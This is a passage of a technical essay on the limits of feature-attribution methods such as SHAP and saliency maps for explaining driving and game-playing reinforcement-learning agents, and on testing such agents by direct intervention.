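This problem extends beyond one curve. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result for methods that are complete and *linear*, which include integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if the policy is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then an input's credit depends only on its own function.

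They treat the reading of credits as a hypothesis test. Suppose the gap is 20 metres, and an analyst wants to know how the policy responds to gaps between 15 and 25 metres. The null hypothesis could be that braking gets stronger as the gap grows, and the alternative that it gets weaker. The analyst sees only the credits and applies some rule to choose between the two. The rule's *specificity* is its probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and its *sensitivity* is its probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Bilodeau and colleagues take both probabilities for the least favourable policy, and prove that for every possible rule

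$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always rejecting gives 0 and 1. No rule based on credits can guarantee a better combination than guesses like these.

The theorem has two main assumptions. At least part of the baseline must lie outside the range under study, here 15 to 25 metres. The set of possible policies must also be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Moderately sized neural networks usually meet the second assumption, but weighted sums don't, and their credits do reveal the response.

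The one-input case shows why the theorem holds. If the baseline is a gap of 100 metres, the credit for a gap of 20 metres is the output at 20 metres minus the output at 100. The policy's behaviour between 15 and 25 metres does not restrict its output at 100, so a network can combine any slope near 20 metres with any credit. The full proof constructs such a network for every pairing of local behaviour and credit.

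This is a worst case over all policies a network could represent, including many that training would never produce. It rules out a guarantee, but credits could still be informative about typical policies.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also look at averages. For curves of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve, they state that the credit at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. With $n = 2$ and baselines that average 0 and have a mean square of 0.75, the figure is about 31 per cent. But a single baseline at 0.8 also meets their stated condition, and it gives the wrong sign only about 2 per cent of the time, because the curve rarely turns between a baseline and an observation that are so close. The result therefore seems to hold only if the baselines are centred on zero.

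Their experiments are harder to dismiss. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then checked how well the credits predicted the direction of the change and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on images. A highway agent's observation is a table, so the gradient may be the better tool for very small changes.

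The proposed remedy is to query the model directly. Suppose the probability of "slower" cannot change by more than 0.05 per metre of gap, and an analyst wants to find any departure of 0.1 or more from its current value over a 40-metre range. Testing the policy every two metres takes 21 evaluations and cannot miss such a departure, because at least one test point lies within a metre of the peak and must itself show a departure of at least 0.05.

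Bilodeau and colleagues prove a similar result for randomly chosen test points. The method never gives a false positive, and its chance of missing an effect falls exponentially with the number of evaluations. The number of evaluations needed rises steeply when several inputs change together. In their example with ten inputs, about 20,000 evaluations give a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect, and running that many is still feasible for a small policy network.

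### Averaging over many decisions

Averaging removes errors that vary at random from one decision to the next, but not an error caused by the baseline, because every decision uses the same baseline.

Suppose the agent in the lane-change example spends equal time at all proximities between 0.6 and 0.9. At every moment the credit is positive and the slope is negative, with averages of 0.72 and −2. Given enough drives, a t-test would confirm that the average credit is above zero. An analyst might then conclude that closer cars make this agent more likely to change lanes, when they make it less likely at every moment of every drive. Replacing the single baseline with a set of baselines between 0 and 0.1 would lower the average credit only to about 0.53.

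A scatterplot of credit against proximity works better here. If proximity is the only input, its credit is the output minus a constant, so the plot reproduces the policy's curve, including its downward slope. But when inputs interact, the credit to proximity also depends on speed and the neighbouring lanes. These usually vary with proximity, so a trend in the plot may be due to them.

Mean absolute credits prevent cancellation between decisions, but not within one decision. Suppose a policy reads two yes-or-no inputs, which indicate whether the car ahead is close and whether its brake lights are on. In the recorded drives, both inputs are yes half the time and both are no the other half.

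| Close | Brake lights on | Braking | In the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 0.5 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | No |
| No | Yes | 1 | No |

When both answers are "yes", revealing closeness first raises the expected braking from 0.25 to 0.5, and revealing it second lowers the braking from 0.75 to 0.5. The two changes cancel, so closeness has a Shapley value of zero. Its value is also zero when both answers are "no", so its mean absolute credit over all the recordings is exactly zero. Yet if closeness changes from "yes" to "no" while the brake lights stay on, braking rises from 0.5 to 1.

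Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, construct examples in which even the recorded data clearly show that the function depends on an input, although that input's SHAP values are all zero. This again happens because marginal hiding evaluates the function on combinations of inputs that never occur, and the function's values there can mask the input's effect.

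To solve this, they shuffle each column of the data independently and compute SHAP values for the shuffled rows. In the braking example, this makes all four combinations equally common, and the mean absolute credit for closeness rises to 0.125. They prove that an input with zero credit after shuffling has no effect on the output for any combination of recorded values, and that a small average limits the harm from dropping the input. The result also holds for KernelSHAP.

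For driving, shuffling is better at showing that the policy ignores an input than at showing that it relies on one. Shuffled traffic contains impossible scenes, so an input can receive credit for affecting the policy's behaviour only in situations that never occur on the road.

### Credit for an input the policy never uses

With conditional hiding, even a non-zero credit doesn't prove reliance, as the removal company's hiring system showed. The unused input's credit can be large if it is closely correlated with a used one. Suppose a policy's braking equals the closeness $c$ of the car ahead, and the policy ignores the closing speed $s$. Both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, follow bell curves and have a correlation of $r$. The conditional Shapley values are then

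$$\phi_s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,r\,s, \qquad \phi_c = c - \tfrac{1}{2}\,r\,s$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and a closing speed one standard deviation above average, the unused input gets a credit of 0.4. This credit would appear in every new batch of similar traffic, so neither a small p-value nor more driving would reveal the mistake.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that marginal hiding is the right way to drop an input on causal grounds. Their reason is that an analyst can set a program's input to any value, regardless of what causes what in the outside world.

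*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the view that crediting unused inputs can reveal an undesirable proxy. In redlining, for example, a model discriminates against a group through a related variable such as neighbourhood. The paper nevertheless finds serious problems with both conditional and marginal hiding.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers an intermediate approach that uses knowledge of cause and effect to split an input's contribution into a direct and an indirect part. For example, if the car ahead slows down, the gap starts to close, so that car's speed indirectly affects a policy that reads only the gap. Reliance, as defined here, includes only the direct part.

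### Testing explanations of game-playing agents

In the classic test of such explanations in reinforcement learning, *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) used video games to study *saliency maps*, which colour the parts of an image according to how strongly the network's output reacts to changes there. They also searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents in which the evidence was a saliency map. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. For one of those three, the evidence was just more saliency maps from other runs. For the other two, researchers changed something to see how the agent responded.

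Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own, using versions of two Atari games whose state they could alter directly. The first was for Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. Saliency was high around a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at such tunnels. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the saliency grew or faded depending on where the tunnel was, rather than simply moving with it.

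In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Researchers changed the displayed number in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it at random. Each change affected the agent's earned points by a different amount, but the saliency of the score stayed nearly the same. So the agent's play depended on the displayed score, but how much each change would harm its performance could not be predicted from the score's saliency.

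The third explanation is the closest to driving because it involves the distance to other moving objects. Enemies near the player seemed more salient, as if the agent had learned to watch for them. Over 1,000 frames of one episode, the distance to one of the five enemies correlated with that enemy's saliency (r = −0.275, p ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁹). When the researchers moved the enemy closer or further away, they found no detectable effect (r = −0.028, p = 0.75).

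The tiny p-value may overstate the evidence because the calculation evidently treated consecutive frames as independent. If the frames were equivalent to only 50 independent observations, the p-value would be about 0.05. For another enemy, the correlation was significant in the opposite direction.

The second half of the comparison, in which the researchers moved the enemy, was too imprecise to show that distance has no effect on saliency. Saliency fell by 0.011 per unit of distance, slightly more than the 0.008 in the original frames, but the 95 per cent interval for the slope runs from roughly −0.08 to 0.06. The experiment also measured saliency and not the agent's moves, so the agent might still avoid nearby enemies whatever the saliency map looks like.

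Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but not for explaining it. The same seems true of attributions, which can suggest what to change in an experiment.

### Hiding an input from a trained agent

Engelhardt and colleagues hid one input at a time from their simulated agents and compared each input's importance score with the agent's average return over 100 episodes without that input. If importance reflects reliance, hiding a more important input should lower the return more, so importance and return should be negatively correlated.

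| Task | Inputs | Correlation of importance with return when blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming robot | 8 | −0.91 |
| Moon lander | 8 | −0.83 |
| Two-legged walker | 17 | −0.69 |
| Four-legged robot | 27 | −0.56 |
| Running robot | 17 | −0.53 |
| One-legged hopper | 11 | −0.04 |

In five of the six tasks, importance was a useful though imperfect guide to which inputs the policy relied on. The correlations are imprecise because each is computed from only 8 to 27 inputs. For example, the interval for the moon lander runs from about −0.97 to −0.30.

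The hopper is the exception because hiding any input ruined its performance, which left almost no difference between inputs for the importance scores to predict. The same could happen with a driving agent if hiding any input led to an early crash. The return would then be a poor measure of how much the agent relies on each input.

Averaging would also be misleading for the swimming robot, because the average return would suggest a moderate loss that hardly any episode showed. Without the angle of its front segment, the robot performed either very well or very badly. It could still sense how fast the segment was turning, but that speed is zero at the end of a swing to either side, so the robot had to guess which side the segment was on.

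For the hopper, Engelhardt and colleagues also trained new agents without the hidden input, and most did far better than the blinded agent. For 8 of the 11 inputs, the new agents reached a return of about 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for an agent with all its inputs. Blinding shows whether a particular trained network relies on an input, while retraining shows whether the task can be learned without it. If a driving agent crashes when its gap input is frozen, but a new agent learns to drive safely without that input, the first agent relied on information it could have obtained in another way.

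A policy can also rely on inputs that look dispensable when tested one at a time. Engelhardt and colleagues found that hiding several inputs together often destroyed performance, even when hiding each one alone had done little harm. A highway agent might similarly cope without the gap or without the relative speed, but not without both.

### Later tests

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that seemed to play the table-tennis game Pong for sensible reasons. Maps of important image regions highlighted the ball and both paddles. But the opponent's paddle always follows the ball, so the agent could use it to work out where the ball was. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agent could no longer even catch the ball. The maps had not shown how essential the opponent's paddle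 was.

Hiding the opponent also gives the agent an unfamiliar image, and it might fail for that reason alone. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, address a related objection, that a changed game may just be harder. They chose changes that should make games easier or leave them about as hard, such as an opponent that stands still after returning the ball, or a road on which all the cars have stopped. People scored higher after the change on 13 of 15 games. IMPALA, the best of the deep learning agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. This is strong evidence that the agents had relied on details that people don't need. However, when a change affects several inputs, a lower score doesn't show which of them was responsible.

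The closest driving experiment is in *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025). Its driving program learned by imitating an expert program, not by reinforcement learning, but it receives a list of objects with positions and speeds, much as a highway agent does. The researchers could therefore move a single object and observe the new plan. In one scene, a parked vehicle pulls out in front of the car. As the distance to the vehicle shrank, the program correctly planned to drive more slowly, but below 6 metres it planned to drive straight into the vehicle at 36 kilometres per hour.

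An average over all distances could easily miss this reversal. Gerstenecker and colleagues explain that training included no such late manoeuvre. They also turned the car on the spot while oncoming traffic blocked the other lane. In all four scenes they tested, the planned speed jumped once the car had turned by about 10 to 15 degrees. The expert turned out only when the road was clear, so the program had learned to treat the car's angle as a sign that it could go.

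*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) is the most recent comparison of attributions with direct interventions. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a small network to classify film reviews as positive or negative from 116 features of a language model's internal activity. They computed credits for the features, then changed each feature inside the language model and measured the effect on the language model's output. The sizes of the credits from SHAP and integrated gradients correlated at only about 0.28 with the sizes of the effects, and the signs of the credits did not predict the direction of the effects. Yet the attribution methods agreed with one another fairly well (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80), so agreement between two methods is poor evidence that either is right.

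Part of the mismatch may come from the design, because the credits explain the small network while the interventions measure the language model. The study's result on averaging is still relevant. Credits for a single sentence correlated slightly with the direction of the effects in that sentence (about 0.09), but credits averaged over many sentences had a correlation of −0.44.

### Changing the gap to the car ahead

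The corresponding experiment is fairly easy in simulated driving. An analyst saves moments from many drives, changes the gap to the car ahead, and compares what the agent does with and without the change. The moments should include some in which the agent did not brake.

The analyst can make the change either by editing one number in the observation, which tests reliance exactly as defined, or by moving the car in the simulator and letting the simulator compute a new observation, which keeps linked inputs consistent. If the highway table lists vehicles by distance, moving one car can change the order of the rows. If the agent also receives the previous second's observation, the car's position must change there too, or the car will seem to have jumped. Any flag that marks a lane change as safe may also need to change.

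Moving the car ahead can also accidentally change other relevant things, which Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention. For example, pushing the car forward by 20 metres may put it right behind a lorry, and the agent may then respond to the lorry. It is best to discard such scenes and use only gaps that occur at similar speeds in ordinary drives.

If the agent responds when the car moves but not when only the gap number changes, it is probably using another input that changes with the car's position.

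A single changed gap is not enough, because the response may reverse, as it did in the parked-vehicle scene. Testing gaps of 10, 15, 20 metres and so on up to 80 gives a curve for each saved moment. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, summarise such curves for image classifiers by the average size of the slope:

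$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x_k)\right|$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_K$ are evenly spaced values of the property being changed. For the lane-change curve $4x(1-x)$, the outputs at 0 and 1 are equal, so comparing the two ends would suggest no effect. The average size of the slope is 2. This measure has no sign, so the analyst should plot the curves as well.

Penzel and Denzler also run a significance test that shuffles the outputs along the curve. The probabilities that a fixed policy assigns to its actions at a single moment are not random, so they do not need this test. If the probability of "slower" changes when only the gap changes, the policy relies on the gap at that moment. Statistics are needed only to generalise to other moments and drives.

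The analyst pairs the policy's outputs at the original and changed gaps, averages the differences within each drive, and treats each drive as one observation. Suppose lengthening the gap from 20 to 40 metres lowers the probability of "slower" by 0.30 on average over 100 drives, with a standard deviation of 0.25 between drives. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.35 to −0.25. If the probability at each gap varies between drives with a standard deviation of 0.35, using separate drives for the two gaps would double the standard error.

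It is also useful to change an input that should hardly matter, such as the position of a car far behind in another lane, by a similar proportion and compare the effects. If they are equally large, the policy may simply be sensitive to any unusual observation.

### From one action to the whole drive

A change in one action may not affect the rest of the drive, so the experiment should measure both the policy's actions and their outcomes. Beechey and colleagues also treat an agent's behaviour and the outcomes of that behaviour as separate things to explain.

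To measure outcomes, the analyst starts two copies of the simulator from the same saved moment, with the same random numbers, and changes the gap in one of them. Both run for perhaps 20 seconds, and the analyst compares hard braking, the shortest gap, collisions and the return. The two drives gradually diverge as the other cars react, so later differences are weaker evidence about the original decision. In recorded traffic the other cars don't react, and a car that has been moved may drive through another.

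| Immediate action | Rest of the drive | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The policy relies on the gap at that moment, and its response probably affects the drive |
| Changes | Stays about the same | The policy relies on the gap, but later decisions or safety rules compensate |
| Stays the same | Changes | The different traffic affected the drive later, which is not evidence of reliance at that moment |
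| Stays the same | Stays about the same | The policy does not respond to the gap in these situations, or other inputs make up for it |

In the first row, the altered traffic could still have caused some or all of the later change, because a longer gap gives the car more room even if the agent acts the same way.

The analyst can avoid this problem by instead leaving the traffic alone and giving the policy a wrong reading for the whole drive. Suppose the agent usually follows at 40 metres, and the analyst adds 10 metres to every gap reading. If the agent controls its distance by that input alone, it should now follow at about 30 metres, where the reading is again 40. If it settles at 36 metres, other inputs probably contribute. If it stays at 40, it doesn't use this input to keep its distance. Subtracting 10 metres is a safer first test, because an agent that relies on the reading will drop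 back instead of moving closer.

The results can also explain a puzzling attribution. If the gap receives large credit but small changes to it have no effect, the policy may respond only at gaps nearer the baseline, as at the peak of the lane-change curve. If the gap receives no credit but changing it alters the action, the original gap may have equalled its baseline, or positive and negative effects may have cancelled. In both cases, the intervention is better evidence of what the policy would do at a different gap.

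## What the results say about the agent's general behaviour

Suppose an analyst changes the gap to the car ahead in simulated traffic and finds that a longer gap makes the agent less likely to brake. It is tempting to conclude that the agent drives carefully. Several weaker conclusions lie between the experiment and that one, and each needs evidence of its own:

| Claim | Further evidence it needs |
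|---|---|
| The gap matters in the situations the agent met | Changing the gap in a random sample of those situations changes the action |
| The gap matters in most drives | A count of the drives in which it does |
| The gap matters in other traffic | The same experiment in that traffic |
| The agent aims to avoid collisions | Situations in which that aim and other possible aims call for different actions |
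| The agent is safe | Crash rates in the traffic where it will drive, including rare and dangerous situations |

An average effect can't show that an input matters in most drives. If lengthening the gap lowers the probability of "slower" by 0.60 in half the drives and has no effect in the rest, the average reduction is 0.30, the same as if it were 0.30 in every drive. To support a claim about most drives, the analyst has to choose a minimum effect, such as 0.05, and count the drives that reach it. If 90 of 100 independent drives do, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of drives that reach the minimum runs from about 83 to 94 per cent.

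### The agent affects which situations it meets

A driving agent partly determines its own test conditions. The average effect of an input is

$$\bar\Delta = \sum_k w_k\,\Delta_k$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the effect in one kind of situation and $w_k$ is the share of decisions that the agent makes in it. If the situations are narrowly defined, the effects depend only on the policy. The shares depend on the policy and the traffic together.

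Suppose a longer gap lowers the probability of choosing "slower" by 0.30 when the agent is following a slower car, and has no effect otherwise. An agent that spends 60 per cent of its time behind slower cars has an average effect of −0.18. A second agent responds to the gap in the same way but changes lanes earlier, so it spends only 5 per cent of its time behind slower cars and has an average effect of −0.015. Moving the first agent to an emptier road could produce the same drop without any change to its network.

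An analyst who knows the effect in each kind of situation can recalculate the average for a different mix of traffic. This works only for situations that have already occurred.

Comparing two agents works better when both receive the same observations. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for agents at different stages of training. They trained the agents by reinforcement learning on video games and on tasks for a simulated human arm, but not on road driving. They calculated "attention" by tracing the network's output back to its inputs with a formula and adding up the shares for each object, such as a ball, rather than by using attention weights. They measured it on the same 50 inputs throughout training, so any change in an object's share had to come from the network and not from the agent reaching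 new parts of the game.

Signed averages are also uninformative with conditional hiding. Beechey and colleagues prove that every input's credit for a given action then averages exactly zero over the situations the agent visits, whatever the policy. When only some inputs are visible, the output is the policy's average over all situations that match them. Averaging this output over all situations gives the overall probability of the action, whichever inputs are visible. Revealing one more input therefore changes nothing on average, so the Shapley value, which is a weighted sum of such changes, also averages zero. On the route with two road signs, for example, the arrow's credit for turning right is 0.25 at one sign and −0.25 at the other.

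Averages over part of the drive, such as the braking decisions, can differ from zero, but then they describe only that part.

### Other traffic and events that never occurred

New random traffic from the same simulator settings only shows whether a result repeats under those settings. To test whether it holds elsewhere, the analyst has to change the settings, such as by adding or removing lanes, making traffic denser, or having other drivers brake harder or cut in more often. Even then, some events may never occur in the test.

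There is a simple limit on what their absence proves. If an event happens in a share $p$ of all drives, the probability of seeing none in $n$ independent drives is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 drives without a crash, the crash rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. If each drive lasts 40 seconds, as in the default highway task, that is a crash about every 67 minutes. It takes about 30,000 drives without a crash to show that fewer than one in 10,000 ends in one. A single crash in 300 drives raises the upper limit from 1 to about 1.6 per cent.

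The same limit applies to any event, such as a drive in which the agent's response to the gap is reversed. But it depends on the number of drives in which the event could have happened. If another car cut in during just 20 of the 300 drives and the agent braked each time, it could fail to brake in up to 14 per cent of cut-ins. Staging 300 different cut-ins in the simulator would lower this to 1 per cent if the agent braked in all of them, at least for cut-ins like the staged ones.

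### An input can change the action but not the outcome

Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things one can explain about an agent. *Behaviour* is the action it takes. *Outcomes* are the consequences of its actions, such as its expected return. *Predictions* are estimates of those consequences, made by the agent or by an observer.

The explanations of behaviour, outcomes and predictions all use the Shapley formula, but they differ in how they define $v(S)$, the value when only the inputs in $S$ are visible. For behaviour, $v(S)$ is the probability of an action. For outcomes, it is the return the agent would get if it had to act without the hidden inputs in the situation being explained but had full information everywhere else. For predictions, it is the best estimate of the agent's return that can be made from the visible inputs, while the agent itself still sees everything.

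In the road-sign example, the agent loses 1 point for each action and gains 10 for reaching the destination. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes, so the return is 8 either way. At the second, the correct turn gives 9, while the wrong one takes the car off the map and gives −1. Agent A, which uses only the arrow, again turns at random if it can't see the arrow.

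| Credit for | Arrow, first junction | Distance, first junction | Arrow, second junction | Distance, second junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The turn taken (behaviour) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The return (outcome) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| An estimate of the return (prediction) | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The arrow affects the action equally at both junctions but the return only at the second. The distance affects neither the action nor the return, but it still gets credit for the prediction because an observer who reads "10 miles" can tell that the car is at the first junction and will earn slightly less than average.

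An input might determine which of two equally fast lanes a highway agent takes, so it could change hundreds of actions and leave the return almost unchanged. Another input might matter in only one decision out of a thousand, when a car cuts in. Averaged over those thousand decisions, its effect on the probability of braking would be tiny. But if the agent usually earns 0.3 points per second and would crash without this input 20 seconds before the end of a drive, it would lose 1 point for the crash and miss 6 points of reward.

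Beechey and colleagues use noughts and crosses to show how far outcome credits and prediction credits can differ. Their agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw and the expected return is always zero. No square helps to predict the result, so all the prediction credits are zero. But when the opponent is about to complete a line, the opponent's two squares get the highest outcome credits, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block the line and lose. Similarly, if a driving agent never crashed, the gap would not help to predict crashes, even if the agent avoided them only by watching the gap.

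Some published explanations of driving agents explain the agent's predictions. Bellotti and colleagues, for example, computed SHAP values for their highway agent's Q-values, which are estimates of the return. Beechey and colleagues warn that readers may misunderstand the agent if they take such explanations to be about its behaviour.

### What the agent is aiming at

A claim about an agent's aim is a prediction of what it would do in new situations, especially those in which different aims conflict. The reward is an unreliable guide to what the agent would do. Beylier and colleagues built a version of the game Pong with a second ball that earned nothing, and trained agents still gave it a considerable share of their attention. The researchers then tested 20 agents in 100 trials each, in which an agent could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly went for the ball that earned points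 but sometimes went for the other. Swapping the colours of the balls did not change their preferences.

Driving offers similar tests. Suppose the reward penalises both collisions and gaps below a fixed length. If the car ahead is close but accelerating away, braking reduces the penalty for a short gap but hardly affects the risk of a collision. An agent that brakes there is probably responding to the gap rather than to the risk of a collision. But the test shows only what the agent does, and a habit learned in other situations could produce the same braking.

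Another approach is to find out where a preference came from. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, traced the choices of a driving agent to recorded events in its training. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, with some help from a rule-based teacher. In the final task, it drove around a 232-metre loop in the simulator CARLA, past a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. It had no neural network. Instead, it looked up the expected return $Q(s,a)$ of each action $a$ in a table, where seven coarse features described the situation $s$. Each step of training changed one entry:

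$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves towards its new estimate. If the drive ends, the term for future reward is zero. Irfan and colleagues recorded every update, so they could replay the training exactly while leaving out or changing chosen updates.

An update counted as a "bad experience" if it involved an event such as a collision, leaving the road or touching the edge of the lane. One replay skipped all the bad experiences, and another kept them but removed their penalties. For the final 1,200 training episodes, the agent with the full record reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, while neither altered version reached it from any.

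Some of the damage in those results may simply come from losing training. Bad experiences made up about 22 per cent of the updates in these episodes, and Irfan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove an equal number of ordinary updates for comparison. The fully trained agent did significantly better than an altered version in only three of the six training stages.

The analysis of individual choices is more informative. The researchers examined 47 decisions made shortly before an altered version of the agent failed, and asked why the fully trained agent would have acted differently. In 46 of them, removing a few bad experiences or their penalties made the trained agent choose the same action as the failing version. One experience was enough in 25 cases. Removing the same number of unrelated bad experiences never changed the choice, as one would expect of an agent that stores what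 it learns in a table.

In one case, the agent preferred steering left and braking to driving straight on with the throttle open. The preference came from a single event in training episode 435, when driving straight on in the same situation took the car off the road.

| Training record | Advantage of "left and brake" over "straight and throttle" |
|---|---|
| Complete | 6.14 |
| Event kept, penalty removed | 0.48 |
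| Event removed | −1.49 |

The event shifted the comparison by 7.63 points. The penalty accounted for 5.66 of them, and the other 1.97 came from the event's ordinary reward and the drive ending there. Attributions can't separate a penalty in this way from the event that triggered it.

However, these explanations mostly concern situations the agent seldom met. They cover 140 failed drives, but when the fully trained agent drove from the same starting positions, it passed through the situation being explained only 38 times. Many of the agent's choices were also nearly tied, so a small change in the record could reverse them. The researchers trained only one agent. They expect that an agent with a neural network would need approximate methods instead of exact replay.

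### Whether attributions can show that the agent is safe

An agent can rely on the gap in every drive and still brake too late. Evidence of safety has to come from how it drives, but attributions might help find the moments when it is likely to make a mistake.

In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with three planners, programs that turn the images from six cameras into a planned path. The planners had learned from recorded drives, not by reinforcement learning. For moments from 150 recorded scenes, the researchers searched for image regions that were enough to reproduce the planned path and whose removal changed it strongly. They summarised the credits in three statistics: how concentrated they were over all six images, how spread out within each image, and how unevenly divided among the cameras. They then fitted a formula to predict the planner's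 errors from these statistics.

The formula rated a plan that would hit something as riskier than one that would not about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did about as well on scenes that the researchers had left out of the fitting. The predicted error had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the actual distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. In new scenes, the tenth of moments that the formula rated riskiest included 40 to 42 per cent of the largest tenth of errors, about four times as many as chance would find.

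Some errors were easier to predict from the scene than from the attributions. For the planner UniAD, the car's speed alone had a correlation of 0.40 with the error, compared with 0.30 for the three attribution statistics together. A formula combining the attribution statistics with speed and nine other measures of the scene reached 0.48, so the attributions did add something. It is less clear why. Yang and colleagues expected errors to be more likely when attribution was concentrated in a few places, but their tables don't confirm this because they show every association as positive, whatever its direction.

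The researchers warn against treating the scores as a safety certificate, because the association is statistical and doesn't guarantee anything about a single plan. The planners never controlled a car. Their images were recorded while a human drove, so the test leaves out situations that a planner's own mistakes would create. The method also takes minutes to analyse each moment, which is far too long to give a warning on the road.

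Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, went further by using an analysis of a network's internal features to change how the network drives. Their main model, GTRS, scores many candidate paths on several criteria, such as progress, collisions and obeying traffic lights, and selects the best path. Motzkus and Bernhard group it with "offline reinforcement learning", but it learned to score paths from recordings, not by trial and error in a simulator.

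They trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a small additional network that breaks down the model's internal activity into separate features, only some of which are active at once. They used 256 features. Some corresponded to recognisable things, such as a car ahead or yellow markings at a left turn. One feature had a harmful influence on several scores, and two others were closely correlated with it. When the researchers switched off all three, the model drove better on a benchmark based on recorded traffic:

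| Measure (higher is better) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the features and measured the driving. The model mainly became more cautious, and whether that counts as an improvement depends on how much weight the score gives to progress. The score is also sensitive to changes unrelated to the three features. The model scored 0.524 without the autoencoder, and from 0.418 to 0.552 with other versions of the same type of autoencoder. Switching off randomly chosen groups of three features would show how much of the gain depends on choosing these three.

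The study also shows that examining only the actions a model chooses can be misleading. Motzkus and Bernhard first measured how much the "car ahead" features influenced the scores of the best paths, which avoid the car. When they did the same for paths that would probably hit it, the features influenced the collision scores much more strongly.

### When the attributions look wrong to experts

Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk noted in the highway study that an agent may drive well even if experts find its attributions strange. Such an agent may have a fault that the test drives did not expose, or it may rely on a valid cue that people don't use.

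Before choosing between these explanations, the analyst should rule out a software error and confirm by intervention that the agent relies on the input. These checks are needed even when an explanation of the attributions seems plausible. Beechey and colleagues admit that in an earlier paper they accidentally swapped the attributions of two inputs in a taxi game and then interpreted the swapped values.

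If the agent does rely on the strange input, the next step is to find out what the input stands for and create situations in which the two no longer go together. In GTRS, for example, one of the "car ahead" features affects the score for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that a close car in front often means that there is a junction or a traffic light. The model obeyed the lights almost perfectly in their tests, with a score of 0.999, so the feature did no visible harm there. But ordinary traffic contains few scenes that would reveal a problem:

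| Scene | An agent that reads the light | An agent that only follows the car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Red light, car ahead stops | Stops | Stops |
| Green light, car ahead drives on | Drives on | Drives on |
| Red light, no car ahead | Stops | Drives on |
| Red light, car ahead drives through it | Stops | Drives on |

Only the last two scenes distinguish the agents. An agent that stops in both may still sensibly use the car ahead as an extra clue, for instance when a lorry hides the light.

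Beylier and colleagues found a hidden fault in some agents trained to play Breakout, a game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. They compared four learning algorithms. Agents trained with one of these, QR-DQN, scored about as well as the best of the others but gave the bricks about 60 per cent of their attention, compared with about 20 per cent for two of the other algorithms. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, which has no effect on how the ball moves, the QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their points, while the agents that paid little attention to the bricks played as before. Changing the score display or the wall above the bricks did not affect any of the agents.

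Another of their experiments, in which a simulated arm had to press one of four buttons, is harder to judge. The agents relied more on the arm's sensed position and forces than on vision, even though the buttons were coloured. The buttons never moved, so an agent could learn where to reach without looking at them. Agents trained with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres attended significantly more to the buttons. Beylier and colleagues suggest that the original agents may have overfitted. A direct test would be to move the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones. The agent would probably miss, but that would be a fault only if the buttons could move where the agent will be used.

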